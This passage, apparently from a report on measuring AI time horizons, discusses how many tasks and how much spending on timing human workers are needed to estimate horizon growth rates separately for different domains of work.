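The last column of the table compares a domain where the horizon doubles every four months with one where it doubles every six, so the gap between them grows by one doubling a year. Estimating that growth means measuring both domains at the start and the end. With fresh tasks each time, the four errors combine into a margin of error twice as large as for a single horizon.

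| Tasks near the horizon | Margin for one horizon | As a factor | Time needed to tell the domains apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.7 doublings | 3.4 | 3.5 years |
| 43 | 1 doubling | 2 | 2 years |
| 170 | Half a doubling | 1.4 | 1 year |

A task a quarter as long as the horizon, or four times as long, gives about 70% as much information as one at the horizon, provided the slope is known. Running each task many times helps only a little. Only about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon had results that varied between runs, so unlimited repetition would reduce the number of tasks needed from 170 to about 115. Including related tasks raises the number needed. TH1.1's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, an average of about three tasks each. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, a suite with families of three would need about 340 tasks to match 170 independent ones.

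Current samples are too small to give separate growth rates for many fields. Even if all 30 of an occupation's GDPval tasks were near the horizon, the margin of error would be 1.2 doublings. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per category, which would give a margin of error of two doublings.

The slope matters even more, because the number of tasks needed is proportional to the inverse square of the slope. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.093 for the best models on text-based work. At that slope, estimating a horizon to within half a doubling would take about 7,100 tasks, which is another reason to report success rates rather than horizons for this kind of work.

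### What it would cost to time the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues value an average of 404 minutes of professional work at $361, or about $54 an hour. At that rate, timing four people on each of 170 week-long tasks would take 27,200 hours and cost about $1.5 million. Doing this for ten domains would take 136 years of full-time work and cost about $15 million. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their wage figures probably understate what experienced experts charge. The estimate also leaves out the cost of writing the tasks and of failed attempts.

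A margin of one doubling requires 43 tasks per domain, which lowers the cost to about $370,000 for one domain and $3.7 million for ten.

Buying finished work costs even less. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for past work, so 170 projects would cost about $7,000. But the freelancers reported their own times, and 16% of the projects have no reported time. A sensible compromise would be to buy most of the tasks and time people on a random tenth of them. Timing people on 17 week-long tasks would cost about $150,000. If freelancers' reports are as inaccurate as METR's estimates, which were usually within a factor of four, 17 checks would leave the average error uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. That is precise enough to estimate many growth rates, but only if the designer also checks some short tasks to see whether the error changes with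 task length.

### One horizon or one for each domain

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single number doesn't show that range, and it depends on how much weight each domain gets, which people with different questions will dispute. Results by domain let readers apply their own weights. They also show which kind of work is furthest behind, the one that matters for a project that needs every kind.

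A single horizon also becomes harder to measure as the horizons in different domains diverge. In the 50% mixture at the start of this section, after two years the model would have a 1,024-hour horizon on checkable tasks and an eight-hour horizon on open-ended ones. On tasks between those lengths, it would usually succeed at the checkable ones and fail at the open-ended ones. The combined success curve would therefore be nearly flat around 50%, with each doubling of task length lowering success by only six percentage points instead of 15. The same error in the measured success rate would then shift the estimated combined horizon about 2.6 times as far.

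The main argument for reporting one number for all domains is that it requires fewer tasks. Dividing 170 tasks among ten domains leaves 17 each, few enough that chance alone would create large differences in measured growth rates. Suppose task horizons truly double every four months in all ten domains, and researchers measure each domain twice, a year apart, with fresh tasks. The fastest domain would typically appear to double every 2.5 months and the slowest every ten months. Readers would look for causes of a difference that did not exist, and the most extreme figure would probably attract the most attention.

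Separate horizons are therefore worth publishing only for domains with enough tasks, perhaps at least 43 near the horizon. Domains with fewer tasks can be combined with similar ones until more data exist. A combined figure is still useful for tracking change, as long as its publisher states the weights and keeps them fixed. Fields with no data should be listed as gaps, because omitting them makes the average look more complete than it is.

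### Work that is expensive to sample

Timing people on long collaborative projects would be very expensive. A project that takes five people six months requires about 5,000 hours of work per attempt. Timing four teams would cost about $1.1 million for a single task, and the suite would need dozens of such tasks. These projects also have no single correct human time, since a larger team might finish sooner but spend more hours in total.

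Designers could instead sample stages of real projects, giving the AI the files and messages that existed at a certain point and asking it to complete the next week's work. This is much cheaper, but people have already chosen the direction, divided up the work and caught the early mistakes, so an AI could do well at every stage and still be unable to run the project.

Some work also can't be scored until long after it is finished. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search engine optimisation, which tries to make a website appear higher in search results, because nobody can judge the work on the day it is delivered. Hiring decisions and research plans can take years to judge. If a result takes a year and horizons double every four months, the best models will have horizons eight times as long as the tested model's by the time it is scored.

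Past decisions with known outcomes could be scored sooner, but a model may have read about the outcome in training. The safest cases are decisions whose results became public only after the model's training data ended. Those cases come from a short period, and each new model needs a new set of them. The fixed core of tasks that links one version of the set to the next would therefore be very hard to maintain.
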